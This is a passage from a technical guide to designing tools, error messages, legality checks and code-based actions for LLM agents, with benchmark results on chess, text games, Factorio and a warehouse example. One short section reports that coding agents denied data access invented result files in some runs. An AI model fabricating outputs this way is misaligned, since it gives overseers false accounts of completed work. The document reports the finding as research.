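| tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

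Schemas reduced invalid calls by about 31%, but valid calls that didn't help became more than three times as common. The three kinds of error totaled 6.9 per run with prose and 6.8 with a schema, so the schemas seem to have changed the kind of mistake the model made rather than the number.

The experiment can't show whether schemas improve task success, because the model never completed a task under any description. A more capable model might have turned its extra valid calls into completed tasks. The zero recovery rate also doesn't show that detailed errors are useless, because Sigdel and Baral defined recovery as completing the task after an invalid call, and the model completed no tasks. The three seeds add little because the model ran with deterministic settings. The model still produced invalid calls under both schema conditions, so the experiment tested the effect of describing a format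 without enforcing it.

### What a call returns

The wording of a tool's results is as much a part of its interface as its arguments. Anthropic advises designers to return readable names instead of technical identifiers. It reports, without giving figures, that replacing long random codes with meaningful names, or even with numbers counted from zero, made Claude more precise at retrieval and less likely to invent identifiers in its tests. In the warehouse, `count_stock` should report "desk_lamp" and "shelf 3" instead of two database keys.

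Sometimes the agent needs an identifier from a tool's response to make its next call. Anthropic handles this with an argument called `response_format`, which lets the agent choose between "concise" and "detailed" responses. In its example from the messaging service Slack, the detailed response takes 206 tokens and the concise one 72. The concise response contains the text of a conversation but omits the identifiers needed to fetch the replies, so it saves tokens only if the agent doesn't have to repeat the call to get them.

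Tool results also need a length limit. Claude Code truncates them at 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic recommends telling the agent when this happens and suggesting a narrower search, since an agent that doesn't know a list is incomplete may conclude that an omitted item doesn't exist. Filtering and pagination avoid much of this problem. No single format is best for all results, and Anthropic advises developers to compare JSON, XML and Markdown in their own tests.

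### How error messages affect recovery

Anthropic also recommends error messages that state a specific correction. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested when such messages help. They replayed tasks from the BFCL benchmark up to a certain call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same state with different error messages. The agents could use only the task's tools and had no terminal or clock. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that recovered for five of the seven kinds of failure.

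| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a usable next step | Cause and an unusable next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| too many requests | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

For malformed calls, the error message made almost no difference, probably because the agent could see the mistake in its own call. The message mattered when the cause lay outside the call, as with an expired login. There, it included either a usable step, calling the login tool, or an unusable one, running a terminal command. The instruction to run a terminal command reduced GPT-6 Astra's recovery from 75% to 6%, although the login tool was available. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more literally, which fits the result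 but was not tested separately.

When the error was too many requests, "Operation failed." led to far more recoveries than an accurate explanation, because agents tended to retry after the vague message and give up after the accurate one. GitHub's real message, "Wait before retrying.", led to recovery in only 6% of attempts, while a message that also named the call to repeat reached 88%. The simulation did not enforce any waiting time, so an immediate retry always worked, but a real service might have refused it again.

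Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of the 949 that suggested a next step, half depended on information about the caller that the server couldn't have, such as whether it had a terminal. A simulator's designer knows which tools the agent has, so can always name one of them in the error message.

Weaker models need more help even with malformed calls. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested open-weight models on error messages that named the value to change. When the message appeared in the tool result, as is usual, five of the first six models corrected the call in only 2% to 80% of cases. For most models, the same guidance worked better in a new user turn after the failed call.

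Deleting the failed call from the history was risky. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original error message. It stopped in 2% of cases when a note replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the call stayed in the history and the note followed it.

Woo and colleagues also built the note into the software that runs the model. This raised success after explicit errors on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on the Loud/Quiet benchmark. The software recognised errors from their wording and gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, which probably limited the gain.

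In a small test, a service refused a coding agent access to the data for its task. Without a note, the agent invented a result file in a third of runs with Qwen3-8B and half of runs with Qwen3-32B. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs.

Advice to retry can also cause harm. If `move_item` moves five lamps but its reply gets lost, a second call moves five more. Woo and colleagues therefore want to limit retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat, but they did not build or test this safeguard. In the warehouse, an error message should first state whether anything changed and then name a correction the agent can make: "Nothing was moved. There is no item called table_lamp. Did you mean desk_lamp? If so, call move_item again with that name."

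## Legal and illegal actions

A call can match every declared type and still be impossible. With 40 items, 12 shelves and a cap of 20 units per move, the warehouse's `move_item` has 40 × 12 × 12 × 20 = 115,200 well-typed calls. If 25 of the items are in stock, each in a single stack of six, then each of those 25 can go to any of 11 other shelves in a quantity from 1 to 6. Only 25 × 11 × 6 = 1,650 calls are therefore legal, about 1.4%.

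A *legal action* is a well-formed action that the environment's rules allow in the current state. An action's *preconditions* are the conditions on the state that must hold for it to be legal. `move_item` has two: the shelves must differ, and the first must hold enough units. If $\mathrm{pre}(a, s)$ is true when state $s$ meets the preconditions of action $a$, the set of legal actions is

$$A(s) = \{a \in A : \mathrm{pre}(a, s)\}.$$

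The set of legal moves changes as the agent acts, so a declaration written in advance can't contain it. After the agent moves five of the six desk lamps from shelf 3 to shelf 7, the warehouse still has 1,650 legal moves, but 55 of them are new, replacing 55 that have become illegal.

A designer can deal with illegal calls in four ways, and can combine them.

| Method | In the warehouse | What it requires |
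|---|---|---|
| list the legal actions | the model reads the possible moves before it chooses | a way to find every legal action |
| mask the others | the harness sets the probability of each illegal move to zero | the same, plus access to the model's probabilities |
| check preconditions before execution | the harness tests the move that the model has written and asks for another if it fails | a test for a single action |
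| reject the call with a reason | the simulator replies "Shelf 3 holds only one desk_lamp." | only the simulator's own rules |

The simulator should check legality even if the harness has already done so. In a simulation with several agents, another agent may take the lamps after the harness has listed them. The simulator should also check every precondition before it changes anything. Otherwise `ship_order` could take two of an order's three items off the shelves and then fail on the third.

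### Finding the legal actions in a text game

Text adventures are an extreme case, because the player can type anything. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019), who introduced the Jericho text-game software in *Interactive Fiction Games*, estimate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. A game might recognize 100 million of them, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation.

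Jericho first narrows the choice with *action templates*, such as "put _ in _", which it extracts from each game. A template has at most two blanks. *Zork I* has 237 templates and 697 words, which gives 237 × 697² ≈ 115 million commands. Jericho can then find the commands that work in the current state:

1. It saves the game and identifies the objects that the player can interact with.
2. It fills a template with some of these objects and runs the command.
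3. If the game's internal record of objects and places has changed, it adds the command to the list.
4. It restores the saved game and tries the next combination.

In a published transcript of *Zork I*, the first list has only four entries: open the mailbox, or go north, south or west.

This procedure needs no description of the rules, only a simulator that can save and restore its state. But *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) points out that it is slow. With ten objects in view, Jericho would have to run up to 23,700 commands for one state of *Zork I*. The procedure also occasionally misses an action whose effects lie outside the record of objects. Because it counts an action as valid only if the action changes the game, it would leave `count_stock` off the warehouse's list, although that action is legal and useful.

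An agent that chose from Jericho's lists earned an average of 10.7% of the maximum score, while an agent that filled in templates itself earned 6.1%. Both were small networks trained on each game by reinforcement learning. The difference doesn't measure the benefit of the lists alone, because the first agent had more practice and the second also used the lists during training.

### What a list changes in chess

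In chess, software can list the legal moves almost instantly, but a model without the list has to work them out from the position. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on choosing moves in 1,000 positions and on solving 1,008 puzzles, with and without a list of legal moves. In the table, a top move is one of the three best according to the chess engine Stockfish. Each cell gives the result without the list, then with it.

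| Model | Legal moves | Top moves | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 96.2% | 2.1% → 13.4% | 0.0% → 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% → 97.5% | 29.3% → 25.9% | 15.9% → 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% → 100.0% | 23.7% → 32.7% | 7.1% → 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% → 99.4% | 40.5% → 37.6% | 19.9% → 14.0% |
| o3 | 98.0% → 99.6% | 62.0% → 58.7% | 58.6% → 55.6% |

With the list, almost every move was legal, but three of the five models found fewer top moves and solved fewer puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved less than half as many as it did without the list. One possible reason is that a model with a list can pick a plausible entry without analysing the position. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose better moves on average with the list, because they made fewer illegal moves, each of which counted as a certain loss.

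*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) offers the list of legal moves through an optional tool, `get_legal_moves`. The models played against an opponent that moved at random, and a draw counted as half a win. Without the tool, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%. The main text instead reports that o4-mini improved without the tool, but the baseline in that comparison also shows the board in a different notation. Each score comes from only 30 games.

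When a model in this study made an illegal move, the harness returned an error with the current position, and a model that failed three times in a row lost the game. Illegal moves made up 38% of the recorded errors, and the other 62% were replies that contained no usable action.

Models may choose illegal actions even when they are given a list of legal ones. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models every legal move on each turn in three board games, and some models still made illegal moves. The harness therefore has to check the model's choice even when it supplies the legal options.

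Lists of legal actions can be more important when a model is learning. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful progress at chess during training unless the prompt included the legal moves. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a model trained for *ChessArena*, became a better player but did not learn the rules well enough to play without a list. It solved 10.5% of puzzles with one and only 3.4% without.

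Listing the legal moves therefore changes what a score measures, because the agent no longer has to know the rules and is tested only on its choice among the moves. In an environment that the agent can't fully observe, a list can also reveal hidden information. The warehouse's legal moves show where every item is and how many units there are, so the agent would never need `count_stock`. A designer who wants to test whether an agent looks for stock should reject illegal moves instead of listing legal ones.

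If the stock is not meant to be secret, a short table is better than a full list of calls. At about 30 tokens per call, listing 1,650 calls would use roughly 50,000 tokens on every turn. A table of the 25 items, with their shelves and quantities, gives the same information in 25 lines.

### Weighing usefulness against the chance of success

A mask removes illegal actions instead of describing the legal ones. Hausknecht and colleagues mention a 2018 text-game agent that used a classifier to predict which commands would do nothing and chose only among the rest. A yes-or-no mask doesn't suit a robot, because an attempt to pick something up may or may not succeed.

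SayCan, a robot system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented, uses probabilities instead. It has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". At each step it chooses the skill $k$ with the largest product

$$p(\ell_k \mid i)\; p(c_k \mid s, \ell_k).$$

The first factor is the probability that a language model assigns to the skill's description $\ell_k$ as the next step for instruction $i$. It estimates how useful the skill would be. The second is the estimated probability that the robot would complete the skill ($c_k$) in the current state $s$. A separate network learns this estimate from practice. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill makes no progress.

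Suppose that someone asks for a sponge and there is none within the robot's reach. With these invented figures, the robot would look for a sponge first:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would have chosen to pick up a sponge that wasn't there. Once the robot has found a sponge, its chance of picking it up might rise to 0.80. The product for that skill would then be 0.48, and the robot would pick up the sponge.

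Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when it ignored the chance of success. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's starting situation (64% compared with 18%). The robot fully carried out 74% of the instructions. The success estimates caused 35% of the errors, and the language model caused the rest.

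In a simulator with fixed rules, the second factor is always 0 or 1, so SayCan's rule becomes an ordinary mask. The full rule is more useful when legal skills can fail, as in Minecraft. HERAKLES, the Crafter agent described earlier, uses a similar estimate to choose which skills to offer its language model.

### Models that write their own legality checks

Every new environment needs its own legality check, and writing one by hand takes work. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the checks. Illegal moves had caused 78% of that model's losses in a Kaggle chess competition.

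The model wrote two Python functions for each of 145 text games. `is_legal_action(board, action)` decides whether a move is legal, and `propose_action(board)` returns a random legal move. Lou and colleagues removed lists of available moves from the games' text, so that the code could not simply copy them. The model then improved its code in a loop:

1. A search program keeps all versions of the code in a tree and selects one to improve. It favours versions with a high share of legal moves, but sometimes tries less-tested ones, a method called Thompson sampling.
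2. The selected code plays in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps. A run ends at the first illegal move or crash.
3. The model receives the code and up to five of the failures, with their error messages.
4. The model writes a new version. If `is_legal_action` accepted the illegal move, the model revises both functions. If it correctly rejected the move, the model revises only `propose_action`.
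5. The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

The search took 14.5 rounds on average but 64 for standard chess. In new test runs, the code made only legal moves in all 145 games. Some of these are variants of the same game, including nine versions of the puzzle *2048* and thirteen of the dice game Pig, so the set is less varied than 145 distinct games would be.

In the main comparison, the model chose the moves and the code checked them. If the code rejected a move, the model received a warning and tried again. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker played the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games, with 40 matches per game. It won more matches than it lost in nine of the games, and overall it won 56.3% of matches and lost 38.2%. Across 16 single-player games, Flash's average reward was 0.673 without the checker and 0.745 with it, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

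The results show that the smaller model can make up for its size by avoiding illegal moves, but not that it chooses better moves, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had no checker. The results for individual games are also unreliable, because each single-player average comes from only 20 runs. In the puzzle Lights Out, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only legal moves even without the checker, but its reward rose from 0.73 to 0.84 with it. In the game Bandit, its reward fell by almost half with the checker, while its share of legal moves stayed the same.

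The checkers were also less reliable in these games than in the test runs. The agent still made illegal moves in seven of the 16 single-player games, and its lowest rate of legal moves was 96.6%. The model's choices may have led to positions that had not come up before.

Newer models need such checks less often. Without a checker, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting made only legal moves in 14 of the 16 single-player games. But in Peg Jump, a puzzle about removing pegs from a board, only 78% of its moves were legal.

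Lou and colleagues also tested a version in which code chooses every move and no language model takes part in the game. The search then had to reward good play as well as legality, so each version of the code received the score

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it made an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5r & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the game's final reward, between 0 and 1. After 89.4 rounds on average, the code earned an average reward of 0.870 in the single-player games, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in three, so the code's lead came from large margins in a few games, such as 1.00 against 0.43 in Peg Jump. The runs with GPT-5.2, at two reasoning settings, cost about $640, while the finished code cost almost nothing to run.

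The researchers did not try this version on two-player games, where good play often requires searching through the opponent's possible replies. Its score also measures a different ability, which is how well Gemini 2.5 Flash can program a strategy with feedback from the game.

### Preconditions as functions

A model can also write preconditions for each type of action separately. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, did this for VirtualHome, a household simulator with hundreds of kinds of object but only a few dozen types of action. One function for "open" covers both fridges and cabinets. The equivalent function for the warehouse is short:

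```python
def can_move_item(stock, item, from_shelf, to_shelf, quantity):
    return from_shelf != to_shelf and stock[item][from_shelf] >= quantity
```

The model writes a second function for each type of action to predict how the action changes the home. TESS uses both functions to search for a complete plan before it acts. In each predicted state, it considers only actions on objects that matter for the task and removes those whose preconditions aren't met. A language model then removes actions that are possible but pointless, such as closing a cupboard immediately after opening it. The second function predicts the state that each remaining action would produce, and the search continues from those states.

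With GPT-4.1, TESS completed 85.1% of VirtualHome tasks of a familiar kind, compared with 55.2% for ReAct, which chooses one action at a time. In unfamiliar rooms in ALFWorld, TESS completed 98.5% of tasks, compared with 91.8% for the best of five other methods. These gains come from the whole system, and the main tests of its components don't isolate the effect of the preconditions. In one of those tests, a better search order alone raised success from 64.4% to 78.5%.

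Precondition functions can only use the information the agent has about the state. TESS therefore explores the home until it has seen every object in the task, which takes about 20 steps on average with GPT-4.1. It also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes in the meantime.

### Checkers that reject legal actions

A checker can err by accepting an illegal action or by rejecting a legal one. The revision rules in *AutoHarness* respond only when an illegal move occurs, so they don't correct a checker that is too strict. The share of legal moves doesn't reveal this problem either. A warehouse checker that allowed only one unit per move would accept 25 × 11 = 275 calls, all of them legal. It would score 100% while blocking the other 1,375 legal moves, or 83% of the total.

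With this checker, the agent could still move five lamps one at a time. But if the checker wrongly rejected every move to shelf 7, the agent could never complete the task, and the cause would be hard to see from its failed attempts. A precondition that is too strict in TESS could have the same effect, because the search would find no plan. Xu and colleagues note that TESS can't explicitly recognise when a task has no solution, so it would be hard to tell a faulty function from an impossible task.

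A designer with a resettable simulator can test for both mistakes by running sample calls in copies of a saved state and comparing the results with the checker's output. The sample should include calls from successful runs, which a good checker must accept, as well as random calls, because only about 14 in every thousand random calls would be legal in the warehouse.

The designer should also compare the consequences of the two mistakes. In a chess competition where an illegal move can lose the game, a somewhat strict checker may be worth having. In the warehouse, an illegal call uses one turn and returns a useful error message, while a wrongly rejected call may make the task impossible. The warehouse harness should therefore block only calls that are certain to be illegal and pass the rest to the simulator.

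## Programs as actions

The warehouse loop described so far uses *JSON tool calling*, in which the model writes each call as a JSON object and reads each result. In *programmatic tool calling*, also known as code mode, the model writes a program that can contain dozens of tool calls. The simulator executes the same native actions either way, but in code mode the model makes fewer separate decisions and reads less of what the tools return.

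### Moving 25 items

Suppose 25 of the warehouse's items are in stock, each in one stack of six, and none of them is on shelf 12. The agent has to gather them all on shelf 12, but it doesn't know where they are. For each tool it receives a *stub*, a function signature that shows how to call the tool from code:

```python
def count_stock(item: str) -> dict[int, int]:
    """Units of an item on each shelf, such as {1: 0, 2: 0, 3: 6, ...}."""

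def move_item(item: str, from_shelf: int, to_shelf: int, quantity: int) -> str:
    """Move units of one item between two shelves."""
```

The model can then do the whole job with a loop:

```python
items = ["desk_lamp", "table_fan"]  # and the other 23 names
moved = 0
for item in items:
    stock = count_stock(item)
    for shelf, units in stock.items():
        if shelf != 12 and units > 0:
            move_item(item, shelf, 12, units)
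            moved += units
print(f"Moved {moved} units to shelf 12")
```

The program runs in four steps:

1. The harness starts it in a *sandbox*, a restricted process that limits what the code can reach.
2. When the program calls a stub, the stub sends the tool's name and arguments to the harness, which checks the call and passes it to the simulator.
3. The result goes back to the program and into a variable such as `stock`. The model doesn't read it.
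4. When the program ends, the harness gives the model whatever the program printed, along with any error message.

The task takes 25 counts and 25 moves in every version. The table compares three ways of making these 50 calls and includes the model's final report as a reply.

| Method | Model replies | Results in the context | Results read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| one JSON call per reply | 51 | 50 | 1,275 |
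| independent JSON calls together | 3 | 50 | 75 |
| one program | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is large for single calls because the harness sends the whole record back to the model at every turn. The model reads one result before its second reply, two before its third and 50 before its last, for a total of 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275. Many models can write several JSON calls in one reply, which reduces the number of turns to three. But calls in the same reply can't depend on each other, so the model needs all the counts before it can write the moves. A program can pass the result of one call straight to the next.

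With the loop, the model writes the shelf number 12 three times instead of copying it into 25 calls, so it has fewer chances to get it wrong. But a mistake in the loop affects all 25 items.

### Fourteen models, with and without code

CodeAct (2024) provided early evidence that models work well when they write their actions as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on tasks with several tools, CodeAct agents had a success rate up to 20% higher than agents that wrote JSON, and needed 30% fewer turns. The comparison of coding agents by Yang, Yu and Desell later found that pass rates differed by at most three points between tool sets, but those agents could run code with every set.

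Patel and colleagues compared the two methods on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026. The models attempted 309 questions from the function-calling benchmark BFCL. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments. Three smaller tests used long chains of dependent calls, large batches of independent calls, and prompts with 128 tool definitions, most of them irrelevant. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

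| Test | Questions | JSON calls | Code | Models that did at least as well with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main benchmark | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 11 |
| chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 7 |
| batches of 7 to 48 calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 13 |
| 128 tool definitions | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 6 |

On the main benchmark, code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models, but its average across all 14 was slightly lower. The other three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. They wrote the characters `\n` instead of line breaks, which caused a syntax error in any script longer than one line. Without these three models, the average was 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

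Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation. The pattern is looser than that, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, made the mistake and the smaller, earlier GPT-5-nano didn't. The test was also harsh on the three models because it ended after one script and gave no credit if the script crashed. An ordinary harness would have returned the error and let the model try again.

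Code did worst on parallel calls, where it should have had an advantage. In the benchmark's two main categories of these calls, it scored 14.1 points lower than JSON on average. The newline errors explain part of this, because questions with several calls tend to need longer scripts. In the separate test with larger batches, where even GPT-4o scored 100%, code did slightly better than JSON. A loop can help with very large batches. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every required call in batches of up to 70, but omitted some in a quarter of the attempts with 72 calls and in every attempt with 100. It omitted none with code. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, wrote all 100 calls correctly with JSON.

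The chaining test can't show whether a program handles real results correctly, because its stubs carried out no operation and only returned their arguments. In one example, the model had to compute the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then use that length as the side of a square. The stub for the circumference returned only the radius, so the program computed 2 × π × 7 itself and passed that on. The test therefore measures whether a model can fill in a series of arguments from its own knowledge. A model can't do this in the warehouse, because it can't calculate which shelf holds the lamps.

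Patel and colleagues report that code's advantage grew with chain length, reaching 18.8 points for chains of at least 12 calls, though that figure is based on very few questions. Across all chain lengths, seven models did worse with code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4% because of the newline problem. Without that drop, code would have had a small lead on average.

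Code didn't save tokens on small jobs either. The instructions and stubs added a fixed number of tokens, so code used fewer tokens than JSON only in batches of more than about 26 calls. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097. But these were single-turn questions with almost empty results, and code saves the most tokens when an agent would otherwise reread long results over many turns.

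### The gateway study

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested agents on such longer tasks, with tools that returned real data. Rai simulated 12 servers with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, inventory and customer support. The tasks included looking up one record to find another, adding up figures from logs, and changing a record only if some condition held. Software checked success by inspecting the final state of the simulated company. A *gateway* is a program that sits between an agent and the servers that provide its tools.

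The agents used one of four configurations:

- **Plain calls:** the model receives every tool definition, writes JSON calls and reads every result.
- **Router and JSON:** a small model, called a *router*, first chooses which tools the agent receives.
- **Code:** the agent searches for stubs and writes scripts, with at most three script runs per task. Only the script's final output returns to the model.
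- **Router and code:** the router chooses the stubs, and JSON calls are available if the scripts fail.

Rai *preregistered* the study, which means he fixed the configurations, measurements and statistical tests before any agent attempted the 119 test tasks. This prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. Three open-weight models attempted each task once per configuration, with their separate reasoning stage turned off. The table gives success rates and average tokens per task.

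| Configuration | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain calls | 85.7%, 26,602 | 86.6%, 16,779 | 36.1%, 74,608 |
| router and JSON | 82.4%, 15,099 | 86.6%, 10,439 | 56.3%, 35,547 |
| code | 99.2%, 4,362 | 89.1%, 5,112 | 55.5%, 7,553 |
| router and code | 98.3%, 5,703 | 93.3%, 3,921 | 67.2%, 9,867 |

Code used 84% fewer tokens than plain calls for Qwen, 70% fewer for Gemma and 90% fewer for Nemotron. Success rose by 13.4 points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron. Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be due to chance, and its typical task took slightly longer with code.

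The main preregistered measure combined success, tokens and time in a single score:

$$U = \text{success} - 0.01 \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{1000} - 0.002 \cdot \text{seconds}.$$

With these weights, using 10,000 tokens lowers the score as much as losing ten percentage points of success. Code improved the score significantly for Qwen (+0.364) and Nemotron (+0.861), but not for Gemma (+0.118). The weights are a matter of judgement, but Qwen and Nemotron still did better with code under four other weightings. Gemma did worse with code when time counted for ten times as much.

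#### Describing what a tool returns

Each stub in the code configurations came with a hint about its return value, such as whether it was a list or a dictionary and which fields it contained. Rai also ran the 119 tasks without the hints, so that each stub showed only that its tool returned a dictionary or a list. He planned this comparison after seeing the main results but before running it.

| Model | Plain calls | Code without hints | Code with hints |
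|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Removing the hints lowered Gemma's score by 22.7 points and Nemotron's by 39.5, and both then did worse with code than with plain calls. Qwen's score fell by only 1.7 points, which was not significant. A study with poorly described stubs could therefore have made code look like the wrong choice for two of these three models.

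The likely reason is that a program has to use each result before the model has read it. With JSON calls, the model can read the reply from `count_stock` and then pick out the shelf. With a script, it has to write the loop above before seeing a reply, and the loop works only if the reply maps shelf numbers to quantities. If the model instead writes code for a list of records, such as `row["shelf"]`, the script crashes. The model can print one result first to check its structure, but that uses one of its three script runs.

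Describing return values is probably the easiest way for a simulator's designer to make code work better. The Model Context Protocol already has a field for this, the optional `outputSchema`. Rai wrote the hints by hand, refined them on practice tasks, and did not test whether a typical `outputSchema` helps as much.

#### Adding a router

The study's central hypothesis was that a router and code together would beat code alone. The router was a four-billion-parameter model that Rai had trained for the job. It selected an average of 2.6 tools per task and missed a necessary tool in only 3 of the 119 tasks, but each decision took about 1.6 seconds.

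The results didn't confirm the hypothesis, so Rai added 119 new tasks to get a clearer answer. With the router, the success rate over all 238 tasks fell from 99.6% to 98.3% for Qwen, but rose from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron. None of the differences in the combined score was significant. The tasks came from only 21 templates, so they provide less evidence than 238 unrelated tasks would. The router may well help weaker models, since Gemma and Nemotron improved in both sets of tasks, but the study was too small to establish this.

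A perfect router would still leave some room for improvement. Rai tested this by giving the agents exactly the tools in the reference solution, although such a list reveals part of the solution. Qwen and Gemma completed all of the first 119 tasks, and Nemotron completed 68.1% of them.

Rai also tested Qwen with larger catalogues, on only ten tasks. With 200 tools, plain calls used about 148,000 tokens per task and code used 7,800. With 2,000 tools, the definitions for plain calls no longer fit in the model's context, while code still completed nine of the ten tasks with about 12,000 tokens. Adding a router to code didn't raise success at either size and at least roughly doubled token use, because the router often missed a necessary tool and the agent had to search the full catalogue anyway.

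The tools in this study returned results instantly, and the practice and test tasks came from the same templates. The token savings could differ a lot in another environment. For example, in a game whose tools each return a few words, a program keeps much less text out of the context.

### The Factorio Learning Environment

*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns the game *Factorio* into a test for agents that act only by writing Python. In the game, a player mines ore and builds machines, belts and power lines. The factory keeps running while the player does something else, whereas a task in the gateway study ended after a few scripts.

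The agent has 10 methods for observing the game and 13 for changing it. For example, `nearest` finds the closest ore or water, and `get_entities` lists the machines in an area. Among the methods that change the game, `place_entity` builds a machine and `craft_item` makes an item by hand. The methods differ in granularity. `rotate_entity` turns a single machine, while `connect_entities` plans a route between two points and places every piece of belt, pipe or power line along it.

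The following program builds a coal-fired drill and checks that it works:

```python
ore = nearest(Resource.IronOre)
move_to(ore)
drill = place_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill, position=ore)
place_entity(Prototype.WoodenChest, position=drill.drop_position)
drill = insert_item(Prototype.Coal, drill, quantity=5)
sleep(5)
drill = get_entity(Prototype.BurnerMiningDrill, drill.position)
assert drill.status == EntityStatus.WORKING, f"Drill is {drill.status}"
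print(drill.status)
```

Four features of the environment matter here.

`place_entity` returns a typed object with fields such as `position`, `status` and, for a drill, `drop_position`, the spot where the drill puts its ore. The program can use these fields directly, so the model doesn't have to copy coordinates from one call to the next.

Each object is a snapshot of the game at the moment of the call and doesn't update itself. The old `drill` object would still contain the status from before the five-second wait, so the program calls `get_entity` again before checking the status.

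Variables and functions persist in a namespace from one program to the next, so the agent can use a variable such as `drill` an hour later, or write a function that builds a row of drills and call it again in later programs. The namespace serves as memory outside the model's context.

**Assertions and exceptions.** An `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false. An impossible action, such as building on an occupied spot, raises an exception with a message that gives the cause. The agent can test some preconditions first, for instance with `can_place_entity`. The environment stops programs that run too long, which protects it from endless loops.

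#### From iron plates to a rocket

The first results are now mainly of historical interest. In "lab play", an agent receives all the materials it needs and must build a factory that makes a given product, typically at 16 units per minute. In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts at 24 such tasks, and GPT-4o in 16.6%. GPT-4o used more assertions (12.8% of its lines of code, compared with 2.0% of Claude's), while Claude used more `print` statements (43.3%, compared with 10.3%). The version that Hopkins and colleagues published at NeurIPS later that year has 33 lab tasks.

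According to the Factorio Learning Environment website, by September 2025 models had succeeded for the first time at tasks in the harder half of the list. Claude Opus 4.1 made no syntax errors, but 23% of its steps still produced an error, nearly all because its code made wrong assumptions about the state of the game. Most agents made little use of the namespace, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro regularly wrote its own functions.

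Results from 2026 are far better, although they come from longer runs with different goals. In *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 played in the same environment for seven days, starting without a finished stock of materials. It researched 24 of the game's 196 technologies and was still making progress at the end. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol launched a rocket, the game's usual final goal, after 13.5 hours of game time with enemies switched off. Late in the game, the model failed to connect parts of its factory and repeatedly carried supplies between them by hand.

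Madden used his own Python library, which gave the model the same limited reach and view of the map as a human player. The difference between the two runs therefore can't be attributed to the models alone.

Agents have also beaten Minecraft by writing programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the Mineflayer library and a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, without human intervention. They died 605 times, but players can continue after dying in Minecraft, so a failed program did not have to end the attempt.

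### Where programs break

#### Stopping halfway

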